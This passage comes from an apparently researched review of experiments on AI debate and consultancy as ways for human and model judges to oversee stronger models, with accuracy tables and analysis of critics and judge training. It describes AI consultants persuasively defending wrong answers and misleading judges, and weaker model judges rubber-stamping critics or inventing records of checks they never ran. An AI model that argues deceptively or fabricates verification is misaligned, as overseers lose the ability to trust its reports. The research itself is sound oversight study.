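Most of the loss was among judges with mainstream views. With a consultant, their accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while that of sceptics rose from 59 to 64. The advantage of debate was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. When a wrong consultant contradicted a correct first verdict, mainstream judges kept it 40 per cent of the time and sceptics 61 per cent. A general distrust of confident advisers may have protected the sceptics, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

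Confidence was again a poor guide in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debates and 0.335 in consultancies, while always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. Debate's advantage may be smaller on other subjects. The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives a range of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

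### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a setup closer to everyday use. They told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and let it give its own answers. They expected trust in the model to increase confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They first guessed alone and were right 55 per cent of the time. They then questioned a chat model for as long as they liked and could change their answers. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's best argument for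 each side before the conversation.

Judges who went straight to the conversation finished with 69 per cent accuracy. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly, a statistically significant difference. Judges who first read arguments for both sides finished with 73 per cent accuracy, which was not significantly better than the other group. They did significantly better on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

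The arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer, whether or not it was right. A participant who began at even odds and shifted by the average amount would have ended at about five to one in favour of the model's answer after conversation alone, and three to one if she had read both arguments first. Since the model was usually right, this extra caution was a drawback, and the group that saw no opposing arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities.

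Every participant met one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38 per cent) answered it correctly. The study by Rahman and colleagues found almost the same rate, 37 per cent, despite using different subjects and a less reliable adviser. Even 38 per cent overstates the judges' skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had given the right answer during the conversation and the person only had to follow it. In 40 others, people caught the model in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or lied competently.

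The second study gave people far more time and let them consult independent sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and the freelancers were right 74 per cent of the time after their research. Others in the study also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, and they were right 73 per cent of the time.

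The freelancers' research could have helped them catch some errors but also led them to reject some correct answers, leaving accuracy equal. But in both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The same thing happened to the tenant when she checked clause 9. The study shows that motivated people with a search engine may do no better than someone who simply believes the model. Nobody in it heard an opponent, so it cannot show how much one would have helped.

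### Language models as judges

Removing the opponent reduced accuracy more for Khan and colleagues' model judges than for their human judges. On questions about stories they could not read, the model judges were right 76 per cent of the time in debates and 54 per cent in consultancies, a fall in J from 0.52 to 0.08. They scored 48 per cent when they saw only the question and the answers, and a judge that agreed with every consultant would have scored 50 per cent. The model judges therefore gained almost nothing from the consultant's case.

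As the researchers made consultants better at winning the judge's approval, those arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones, and accuracy fell. In debates, the same kind of improvement raised accuracy. Asking a judge for several verdicts and taking the majority added about 4 points in debates but took away up to half a point in consultancies. Voting cancels out random errors, so the judge must have been making much the same errors each time it assessed a consultancy.

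Khan and colleagues found that longer consultancies helped model judges somewhat, apparently because wrong consultants became less convincing as the judge asked more questions. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In a small trial by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, questioning a lone advocate reduced the advantage of being honest. It is therefore unclear whether follow-up questions can replace an opponent.

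Kenton and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with nine tasks and 128 questions from each. Three were reading tasks with a source text that only the advocates could see. Five covered general knowledge, school mathematics with solutions written as code, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used questions about images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advocates, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. When the experimenters assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the reading tasks and the text-only problems. The main text reports the same result as significant for images, but an appendix does not.

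The researchers also had the advocate defend the answer it preferred, which was right on 88 per cent of the reading questions, 84 per cent of the text-only problems and 71 per cent of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so their J was close to zero. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones.

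On the reading tasks, this tradeoff made open debate less accurate overall than open consultancy, because so few of the advocate's answers were wrong. The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the advocate had chosen them than when the experimenter had. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the advocate got wrong were harder.

Developers have since replaced every model in both studies, and a current judge might resist a lone advocate much better. Newer work is mixed. Elasky and colleagues, using models from 2026, found that debate outperformed their other set-ups once the judge was capable enough. Carro and colleagues, who used weaker models, found that debate did not help in most settings.

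### Why it matters whether the judge can see the source

Suppose the judge thinks the two answers equally likely, and then reads a consultant's case for one of them. How far she should move depends on how much more often she would see such a case if the answer were right than if it were wrong:

odds after reading = odds before × P(case | answer right) / P(case | answer wrong).

A long story contains many lines that can be made to fit either answer. If a skilled consultant can find equally plausible quotations for both, the fraction is close to 1 and the judge should stay at 50 per cent. She also can't learn anything from the absence of damaging quotations because, as Khan and colleagues point out, an honest consultant with nothing to hide looks the same to her as a dishonest one who is hiding them.

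An opponent who has read the story and has a motive to object would probably quote any passage that damaged a claim, so a claim that goes unchallenged is more likely to be true. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters could persuade judges with fewer quotations than consultants used. The judge does not need proof of every statement when such an opponent could have challenged it.

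On a mathematics problem, the judge can check the argument herself, because a wrong step is on the page and she may find it without help. An opponent who points to it saves her effort, but she can see the evidence without one. The comparison with judges who answered alone fits this explanation. On the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, three of the four judges did better with a debate than alone without the source text. All four did better still when they could read the source themselves.

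On the text-only problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that did significantly better with a debate than alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5. The debaters were also Gemini Pro 1.5, so they were no more capable than that judge.

A judge that can see the source may still be unable to use what an opponent points out. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong as a debate judge. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and it often failed to confirm a flaw that the losing debater had correctly identified.

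When judges can see the whole problem, debate therefore loses much of its advantage over a judge who works alone. A one-sided case can still do harm, however. Consultancy did worse than debate on the text-only problems. On the image questions, judges were less accurate after hearing a consultant, who was wrong half the time, than when they answered unaided.

Many everyday cases lie between the hidden stories and the self-contained problems. The tenant could read her whole lease, but she would not check every clause against the answer, the way a judge can check each line of a short calculation. Neither kind of task measures how much an opponent helps when the judge can see all the evidence but there is too much for her to search. For long contracts, medical records and large programs, the loss in accuracy could be closer to the loss on the hidden stories.

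### The results side by side

The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The last two columns divide the single-advocate sessions by whether the advocate was right.

| Study | Judges and material | Debate | Single advocate | Advocate right | Advocate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | People, hidden story | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | People, hidden story | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |
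| Khan and colleagues | People, hidden story | 88% | 78% | – | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, hidden story | 76% | 54% | – | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 claims | 70% | 60% | 84% | 37% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | People, specialist questions | 73% | 69% | about 82% | about 38% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | People with web access | – | 74% | – | – |
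| Kenton and colleagues | Models, nine tasks | Higher | Lower | High | Low |

In the table's row for the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the "debate" was a pair of opposing arguments followed by a conversation with the model, and the last two columns combine both groups of participants. Their advisers were right three times in four, so a person who always agreed would have scored 75 per cent, compared with the 69 and 74 per cent in the table. Always agreeing would score about 50 per cent in the rows for Michael, Khan and Rahman. For Kenton and colleagues, the first comparison comes from consultancy with assigned sides and the second from open consultancy.

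The table also cannot show whether a judge trained in debate keeps any skill once the opponent is removed, because most of these judges had no such training. The model judges worked from a written prompt, and Rahman and Recchia recruited members of the public or freelancers. The difference between two columns measures how much the same kind of judge depends on the opponent, and practice in debates might reduce or increase that dependence.

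The participants in the study by Michael and colleagues came closest to trained judges. Many were competitive debaters, and they learned the correct answer after every session. Debates had been running for four months before the first consultancy, so some participants had probably judged many debates by then. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer still deceived them 40 per cent of the time. No group without that experience judged the same consultancies, so we can't tell whether the practice lowered that figure.

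## Is it the rebuttal that helps, or hearing the other side at all?

An opponent gives the judge a second case to compare with the first, and also replies to the first. When the judge can't see the story a question is about, most of the benefit seems to come from having a second case and comparing the two. When the judge can see the whole problem, most of the benefit comes from a critic's first response to the answer, and later exchanges add almost nothing.

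### Four ways of judging the same questions

Arnesen and colleagues compared four set-ups on 433 questions from the HARD part of QuALITY. The advocates were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The judge was the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, which could not read the stories.

Each advocate wrote two speeches. In debate, both sides wrote their first speech without seeing the other's, then read both before writing their second. A consultant used its second speech to add to its own case.

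| Set-up | What the judge reads | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case, for the correct answer half the time | 68% | – |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sittings | 72% | 4 points |
| Double consultancy | The two cases together | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | Two cases with replies | 77% | 2 points |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points in accuracy, and 7 of those points appear before either advocate has seen any of the other's case. The accuracies are averages over versions of the advocates saved at different stages of training.

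Ensembling can add the 4 points without the judge getting better at finding flaws. Suppose that, on the same question, she gives the correct case a 90 per cent chance of being right and the wrong case 80 per cent. Hearing one case at a time, she accepts both and is right half the time. Her 80 per cent for the wrong answer implies 20 per cent for the correct one, so the experimenters average her two sittings to (90 + 20) / 2 = 55 per cent for the correct answer and record a correct verdict. Her 80 was low by her standards, but she could not have known that after hearing only the wrong case. Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned their judge partly to stop it agreeing with whoever was speaking, so a judge without that training would probably have gained more than 4 points.

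Ensembling may also help because some correct answers have decisive evidence behind them. A judge who hears only the consultant arguing for the wrong answer never sees that evidence and may be left unsure. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of correcting the judge's generosity.

The next 3 points are easier to interpret because ensembled and double consultancy use the same consultants and the same judge. The only difference is that in double consultancy the judge can compare the two cases before deciding.

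### How much of the last two points is rebuttal?

The comparison between 75 and 77 per cent was meant to measure the value of replies, but the two results differ in their speakers as well as their format. Arnesen and colleagues had trained the consultants to convince a judge who heard nobody else, and the debaters to beat an opponent. The debaters might therefore write better opening speeches, which would make the judge more accurate even if she skipped every reply.

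Training against an opponent can improve even speeches that contain no rebuttal. This happened with a second set of models, trained to give only one speech each. Nobody can reply when each side gives one speech, so a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge. Early in training, judges were equally accurate with both. From about halfway through, they were more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. The improvement from training against an opponent could explain all of the 2 points.

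The judge was also just as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. The second speeches added replies and more quotations, so accuracy should have risen if either had helped.

Arnesen and colleagues give two possible explanations. Either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other, or the judge did not use their refutations. The results do not show which is right. The debate about the travelling family suggests that at least some of the replies were poor. One debater dismissed the quotation about building up a community and having many children by saying that the quotation was not about establishing a community, and the judge would lose nothing by ignoring such a reply.

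The size of the debaters is unlikely to fully explain why extra rounds didn't help. A model with more than 8 billion parameters might refute better, but Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used much stronger debaters on the same kind of question and also found no gain from extra rounds.

Replies may matter more on hard questions. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty by asking an early version of the debater which answer it would defend. They called a question easy if the debater picked the correct answer, which it did 66 per cent of the time.

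| Questions | Single | Ensembled | Double | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate's total advantage over a single consultant is 9 points in both rows, but the last step accounts for only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. That step still combines the effects of rebuttal and debate training, and the hard group has only about 150 questions, so the pattern may not hold up. It would matter if it did, because the hard questions are the ones the model would have got wrong if left to choose, and so the ones on which an assistant gives its user a wrong answer.

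### A critic that has read the answer

The judge in those experiments got every line of the story from the advocates, whereas Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the whole task. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of that model, the critic, reasoned about whether the solution was correct and declared whether it agreed. Both then made speeches, and a weaker model judged the solution.

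Michael commented that a setup where the critic is free to agree sounded more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the advocate also chooses its own position.

Their first preprint covered five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Three worked on 976 competitive programming problems and two on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers left out mathematics because benchmarks that check only the final number can pass a solution with an unproved step. They later expanded the study to eight pairings by adding about 740 competition problems, after correcting many of the official answers in one of the sets.

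The table gives the judge's macro-F1. The third column of scores is for a judge given only the bare answer and the critic's first response.

| Task and models (proposer and critic / judge) | Bare answer | One-sided defence | Critic's first response | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
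| Programming, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Programming, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Judges did better with a full debate than with a one-sided defence in three of the original five pairings, and in five of the eight once mathematics was included. In those five, removing every speech after the critic's first response changed the score by less than 0.02. In the three from the original set, removing those speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94 to 99 per cent of tasks.

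Elasky and colleagues conclude that rebuttals add little, but by "rebuttals" they mean only the later speeches. Their critic reads the solution before responding, so its first response is already a rebuttal of the kind that double consultancy excludes. The experiment therefore shows only that the judge can do without the proposer's reply to the objection, not without the objection itself.

On one programming problem, a single objection led the judge to a bug it had otherwise missed. The problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The total is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, which gives *n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*. When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the sample inputs and one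 trivial case, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither model had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

Like the tenant, the judge had checked the answer the first time, but only the parts that were right. After the critic's response, the judge knew where else to look and checked there itself.

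### A second advocate who may agree with the first

If most of the benefit on QuALITY comes from hearing a second case, a second advocate might help with programming too. Elasky and colleagues tried this with two copies of the stronger model. Each wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's, and the judge ruled on both. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a gain that was not statistically significant. For the smaller pairing, it fell significantly, from 0.694 to 0.638. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, but it gives no sign that a second advocate can replace the critic.

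The two results are compatible because only the QuALITY advocates are certain to disagree. The experimenters assign them incompatible answers, so each case counts against the other. In the programming task, both programs can be correct, or both can contain the same mistake, as may well happen when two copies of one model write them. The second program then gives the judge no reason to doubt the first. The second QuALITY advocate also reveals parts of the story, whereas the programming judge already has the whole problem.

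The tenant could have the same problem. If she asked a second model and it also stopped at clause 9, its answer would make her more confident in the wrong date. A model that had to argue for the end of May would at least have searched the lease for something to support that date.

### What the critic changes in the verdicts

The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers can be calculated from the judges' error rates and the proposers' accuracy. The approximate rates for two of the pairings that benefited from debate are below.

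| Pairing | Answers | Bare answer | One-sided defence | Critic's first response | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Correct ones accepted | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| | Wrong ones accepted | 65% | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Correct ones accepted | 65% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| | Wrong ones accepted | 40% | 70% | 49% | 47% |

Compared with a one-sided defence, a debate mainly reduces how often judges accept wrong answers. The rate falls from 61 to 33 per cent in the first pairing, from 70 to 47 per cent in the second, and from 49 to 22 per cent in the Gemini pairing. Judges accept about as many correct answers as they do after a one-sided defence, so the critic is not just making them less willing to accept any answer.

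The comparison with a bare answer depends more on the judge. The Qwen judge accepts too many wrong answers when it works alone, and adding the critic cuts its false acceptance rate by more than half. Opus 4.5 is strict with bare answers and rejects about a third of the correct ones. Removing the critic mainly makes it reject more correct answers, though it also accepts fewer wrong ones.

The proposer's defence did not help Opus 4.5 tell correct answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of both by about 30 points, so Youden's J stayed at about 0.25. With the critic's first response, J was about 0.50.

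### When a defence is worse than none

In mathematics, all three judges did worse with a one-sided defence than with the answer alone. Their macro-F1 scores fell from 0.64 to 0.54, from 0.75 to 0.68 and from 0.63 to 0.54. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from their less capable pairings and found that the defence led to false agreement far more often than the answer alone or a debate did.

The score did not fall comparably in programming or logic, where the defence changed it by between −0.01 and +0.05. The difference may come from what the bare answer contains. A grid of colours contains no reasoning, so an explanation of the rule can help a judge recognise a correct solution. In mathematics, the researchers asked for step-by-step working, so the judge already had the reasoning and a defence could add little except insistence that the answer was correct.

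The choice of baseline therefore changes how useful the opponent looks. With the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate scores 0.06 higher than a one-sided defence but no higher than the bare answer, so it reverses the drop in score that the defence caused. The critic's first response adds more than 0.05 over the bare answer in only four of the eight pairings.

A user who asks an assistant "are you sure?" receives something like the one-sided defence. In these experiments, that defence sometimes helped the judge on logic puzzles, but on mathematics problems the judge did better with the solution alone.

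### When the judge relies on the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must assess the proposer's answers more accurately than the judge does when it sees the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two programming pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as accurate as the judge. In the pairings that did gain, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself.

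The critic helps a better judge less. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the judge's score on programs alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score with the critic's first response stayed at 0.85. Debate's lead over a one-sided defence shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

The judge's instructions also affected its scores, and telling it to be suspicious does not appear to be a dependable substitute for a critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. Removing these and similar instructions raised the 35B judge's score on bare programs from 0.66 to 0.75, apparently because the old prompt had led it to overrule correct solutions. The researchers therefore consider about 0.07, half their original figure, a safer estimate of debate's advantage in this pairing. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's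 score, partly because that judge began returning verdicts in the wrong format.

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts with correct verdicts to find out whether judges checked the critic's claims. In the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge had worked something out for itself in 78 to 100 per cent of the reviewed transcripts. The other two judges checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67 per cent of the reviewed cases with a bare answer and 16 per cent after the critic's first response. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 61 and 25 per cent. No human verified Opus's classifications, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to produce differences that large.

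In one case, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge saw this objection but never checked it against the code. It drew up a table of test cases that assumed a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

Later results cast some doubt on the stronger judges as well. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564 with the gpt-oss models and from 0.775 to 0.522 with the smaller Qwen pairing. The researchers warn against comparing the pairings, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes and makes them on harder questions. The judge would find those questions harder too, which probably explains some of the drop within each pairing.

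Even so, the researchers now think judges probably rubber-stamped the critic's verdict much of the time, despite instructions to verify it. In their first preprint, they had stressed how often the successful judges did their own checking. Both can be true, since a judge may work through a problem and still adopt the critic's verdict. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

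Essay marking also shows this dependence. In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one model describe an essay's strengths and a second respond with its weaknesses, before a judge gave a mark. They studied 173 marks that were far from the human average even though the human markers had agreed closely. They attributed 33 per cent of these errors mainly to the judge adopting the debate's framing, and another 18 per cent to the judge accepting a spurious claim made in the debate. Because the sample contained only errors, it can't show how often debate helped. The full system was usually more accurate than a version without the debate.

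### A judge with only one answer

A judge who reads a case for only one answer cannot get most of the advantage that Arnesen and colleagues measured. Of the 9 points, 7 come from averaging two sittings and comparing two cases, both of which require a case for the other answer. The judge cannot recover those points by reading the one case more carefully.

Judges in single consultancy receive the instruction "you must be able to reason from absence". They are supposed to reject the consultant's answer if a consultant with the correct answer would have had stronger arguments. Imagining that stronger case is difficult, which is the problem Roger saw in regular consultancy. It is hardest when the judge has never read the story, because she has very little to base it on.

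A judge is better placed when it can see the whole problem, because it can look for the flaw itself. Given only the program, the 122B Qwen judge came within 0.05 of its score with a critic. To do this, it had to be able to think of inputs that might break the program, which is the critic's job. But training on debates mostly gives a judge practice in weighing objections that someone else has found.

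## Does training a model judge on debates teach it to check an unopposed answer?

No published experiment appears to have trained a judge only on two-sided debates and then tested it on unopposed answers against a matched control. Mathematically, such a judge could become very good at picking winners and still be useless for assessing a single answer. Experiments in which judges learn from deliberately misleading answers give some reason to think it would do better.

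### A score that works only in pairs

A simple model of a debate judge gives each side's case a score, *s*, and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A wins) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)).

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

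Training adjusts the scores to give the right side of each debate a higher probability, which depends only on the difference between the two sides' scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes none of the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that this holds even if the constant differs from one question to the next. If every score were 10 too high, a developer could discover this by testing the judge on a few labelled answers and then subtract 10, but no single correction works if each question has its own offset.

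Take a judge that has seen one easy question and one hard one:

| Question | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Probability of the correct side in a debate | Single answers, cut-off at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1 | 88% | Accepts both |
| Hard | −1 | −3 | 88% | Rejects both |

This judge picks the correct side in both debates. When it sees single answers, it accepts half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its J is zero. With a cut-off of 2, it would accept only the correct answer to the easy question and get three of the four verdicts right. No cut-off would get all four right, because the wrong answer to the easy question scores higher than the correct answer to the hard one.

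The more the offsets vary between questions, the less accurately the judge can assess single answers, even though it still picks the right side of every debate. In the example, the midpoints of the two questions lie 2 above and 2 below zero. If the offsets of many questions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the best possible cut-off would give 69 per cent accuracy on single answers. With a standard deviation of 4, it would give 60 per cent.

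A real debate judge usually reads both cases as one transcript and names a winner, so it may never score either case separately. When one case is missing, the judge's behaviour depends on what it learned before debate training. A language model may already have learned a lot about what correct answers look like from its training text, which could keep its offsets small. The argument shows only that debate training does not force the judge to learn a threshold.

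### One side must be wrong

Debates also let a judge find the correct answer by ruling out the wrong one. Suppose a judge recognises 40 per cent of correct answers as correct and 40 per cent of wrong answers as wrong, and guesses on the rest. In a debate, it needs to recognise only one of the two answers. If its chances of recognising each are independent, it knows which answer is correct in 64 per cent of debates and guesses right in half of the others, for an accuracy of 82 per cent. With a single answer, it knows whether the answer is correct 40 per cent of the time, and its accuracy is 70 per cent.

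Training on debates rewards a judge for picking the right side, whether it checks that side's claims or only finds fault with the other's. The judge could therefore learn to look for the weaker speech and choose the other side without examining its claims. This would often work in debates, but it would be impossible with one answer because there is no opposing speech to reject.

The base rate of correct answers also changes. Each side of a two-answer debate is right half the time, so a well-calibrated judge learns to start from even odds. Suppose it then judges an unopposed answer from an assistant that is right nine times in ten, and the case for the answer is slightly weak, which should halve the odds. If the judge still starts from even odds, it ends at 1 to 2 and rejects the answer, when it should have started at 9 to 1, ended at 4.5 to 1, and accepted it.

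On a log scale, the judge's estimate is too low by log 9, or about 2.2. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the general formula for this bias, which arises whenever the mix of accepted and rejected answers in training differs from the mix in use. An operator who knows both mixes can correct the estimate by adding 2.2, but only if a score of zero means the same thing on every question, which training on pairs does not ensure.

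### Letting the judge reject both answers

Rho and Lee propose a way to fix the zero point of a reward model. Their labellers look at several answers and may pick one or reject them all. Rejection has a score of zero, so the score of an answer becomes

*s*(A) = log P(labeller picks A) − log P(labeller rejects everything).

A positive score means that people would rather have the answer than nothing. Training now also determines the offset of the scores, because adding 10 to both answers' scores would make rejection look far too unlikely.

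An experiment tested this on film reviews, using a model with only 270 million parameters and a program that simulated the labellers. When the system generated 32 candidates and kept the one with the highest score, the reward model classified 54 per cent of the unacceptable winners as acceptable. Using a stricter cut-off and checking the candidates in two batches of 16 reduced this to 16 per cent. The experiment varied the selection rule but not how the reward model was trained, so it doesn't show how much the option to reject everything contributed.

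Debate trainers could offer a similar option. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a plan to let a debate go undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. But with known answers as labels, one side of each debate is always right, so a judge would learn never to choose "neither". Trainers would need to add some debates between two wrong answers, which would be easy with QuALITY because every question has three wrong options.

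### Can comparisons teach a judge to check?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can also learn to check answers by solving the problem itself. Given two answers to a mathematics problem, it might work out its own and see which one matches. It could check a single answer the same way, so the missing opponent would matter much less.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 pairs, each with a good answer and a worse one, and rewarded the judge for naming the better answer. The judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck whether each answer was correct. On pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the largest trained judge was 86 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for the model it started from.

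One version of the judge scored each of the two answers separately from 0 to 10 and was rewarded if the better answer got the higher score. Only the order of the scores mattered, so a judge that gave 9 and 8 received the same reward as one that gave 3 and 2. All five benchmarks in the study ask which of two answers is better, so a good result on them does not show that a 7 on one question means the same as a 7 on another. The pairs contained plain answers without any debate about them.

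If the critic in a debate is usually right, a judge rewarded only for its verdicts may never learn to do more than agree, because agreeing is easier than checking and earns nearly as much reward. Elasky and colleagues did not train their judges, but the weaker ones already checked less when a critic was present. When those judges did attempt a check, they more often produced a rationalisation, or an invented record of working through an example, than a test that could settle the matter. Training on such debates might strengthen either the real checks or the habit of agreeing.

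### Grading alone and grading side by side

Even without training, model judges grade an answer better when they can see another one. *MENLO* (2025) had judges rate how natural answers sound in 47 languages on a five-point scale, either one answer at a time or two together. Seeing both raised macro-F1 by up to 12.4 per cent and accuracy at picking the better answer by up to 18 per cent.

The researchers also showed judges three graded examples before each single answer. The examples improved the marks but hardly improved the ranking, as we would expect if they taught the judges how to use the scale without making them better at telling answers apart. A debate-trained judge might respond similarly, in which case a few labelled answers would be an easy but partial fix.

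*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5. When the model scored single answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, so many answers to the same question tied. In a sample of 7,000 pairs, 3,662 tied although the reference standard preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those tied pairs directly, it picked a winner in 98 per cent of them, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. It could evidently detect differences that its single scores did not show.

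Neither study trained a judge on pairs, but *Pair2Score* (2026) did so for essay marking. It may be the closest test of whether learning to compare texts helps a model mark one at a time. The models first learned to pick the better of two essays and then learned to give marks. In 11 of 15 evaluations, a model trained this way beat one trained on marks alone.

That count makes the preparation look better than it should, because each evaluation compared the best of at least five versions with a single baseline. If all the versions and the baseline had been equally good, the baseline would have come first in at most about one evaluation in six, or two or three of the 15. It came first in four, and no version won more than three. The result is compatible with a benefit from some kinds of preparation, but it gives no reason to expect one in general. The models also received ordinary marks in the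 second stage, which supplied the scale that training on pairs leaves out.

### A judge that improved at debates

Radhakrishnan's experiment at Anthropic is more relevant to the question because its judge did learn from debates. The debater and the judge both started from versions of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, and trained together on 1,586 questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Each debater wrote one speech without reading the other's, and tried to answer likely objections in advance. The judge, which could not see the stories, learned to predict the correct answer from the two speeches.

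A second judge trained on the same questions and answers without any speeches. The table gives the accuracy of both on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge with both speeches | Judge without speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge with speeches is an average over debaters of differing strength, so better debaters should not explain the rise. The other judge's results stayed flat, which is evidence against the idea that training taught the judges the usual phrasing of correct answers in QuALITY. The judge with speeches seems to have become better at using them.

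The judge could have become better at comparing two speeches or better at assessing each one. Another result slightly favours the second possibility. Judges were much less accurate when one debater was more skilled than the other, but the fully trained judge's accuracy fell less. An unopposed answer resembles a debate in which the other side has no skill, so a judge that handles uneven debates well may also be able to assess an unopposed answer. The resemblance is loose because even a weak opponent shows the judge what the alternative is.

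The experiment already had most of what a direct test would need. To select persuasive speeches for the debaters, Radhakrishnan showed a judge each candidate speech beside a dummy, a single sentence that asserted the other answer without arguing for it, so the speech was almost unopposed. Comparing the accuracy of the step 0 and step 50 judges on those transcripts would have come close to measuring transfer to unopposed answers. The post instead proposes freezing the trained judge and giving it debates on a new kind of task. That would test whether the skill transfers to other kinds of task, but the judge would still have two sides to read.

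### A judge trained on lone advocates as well

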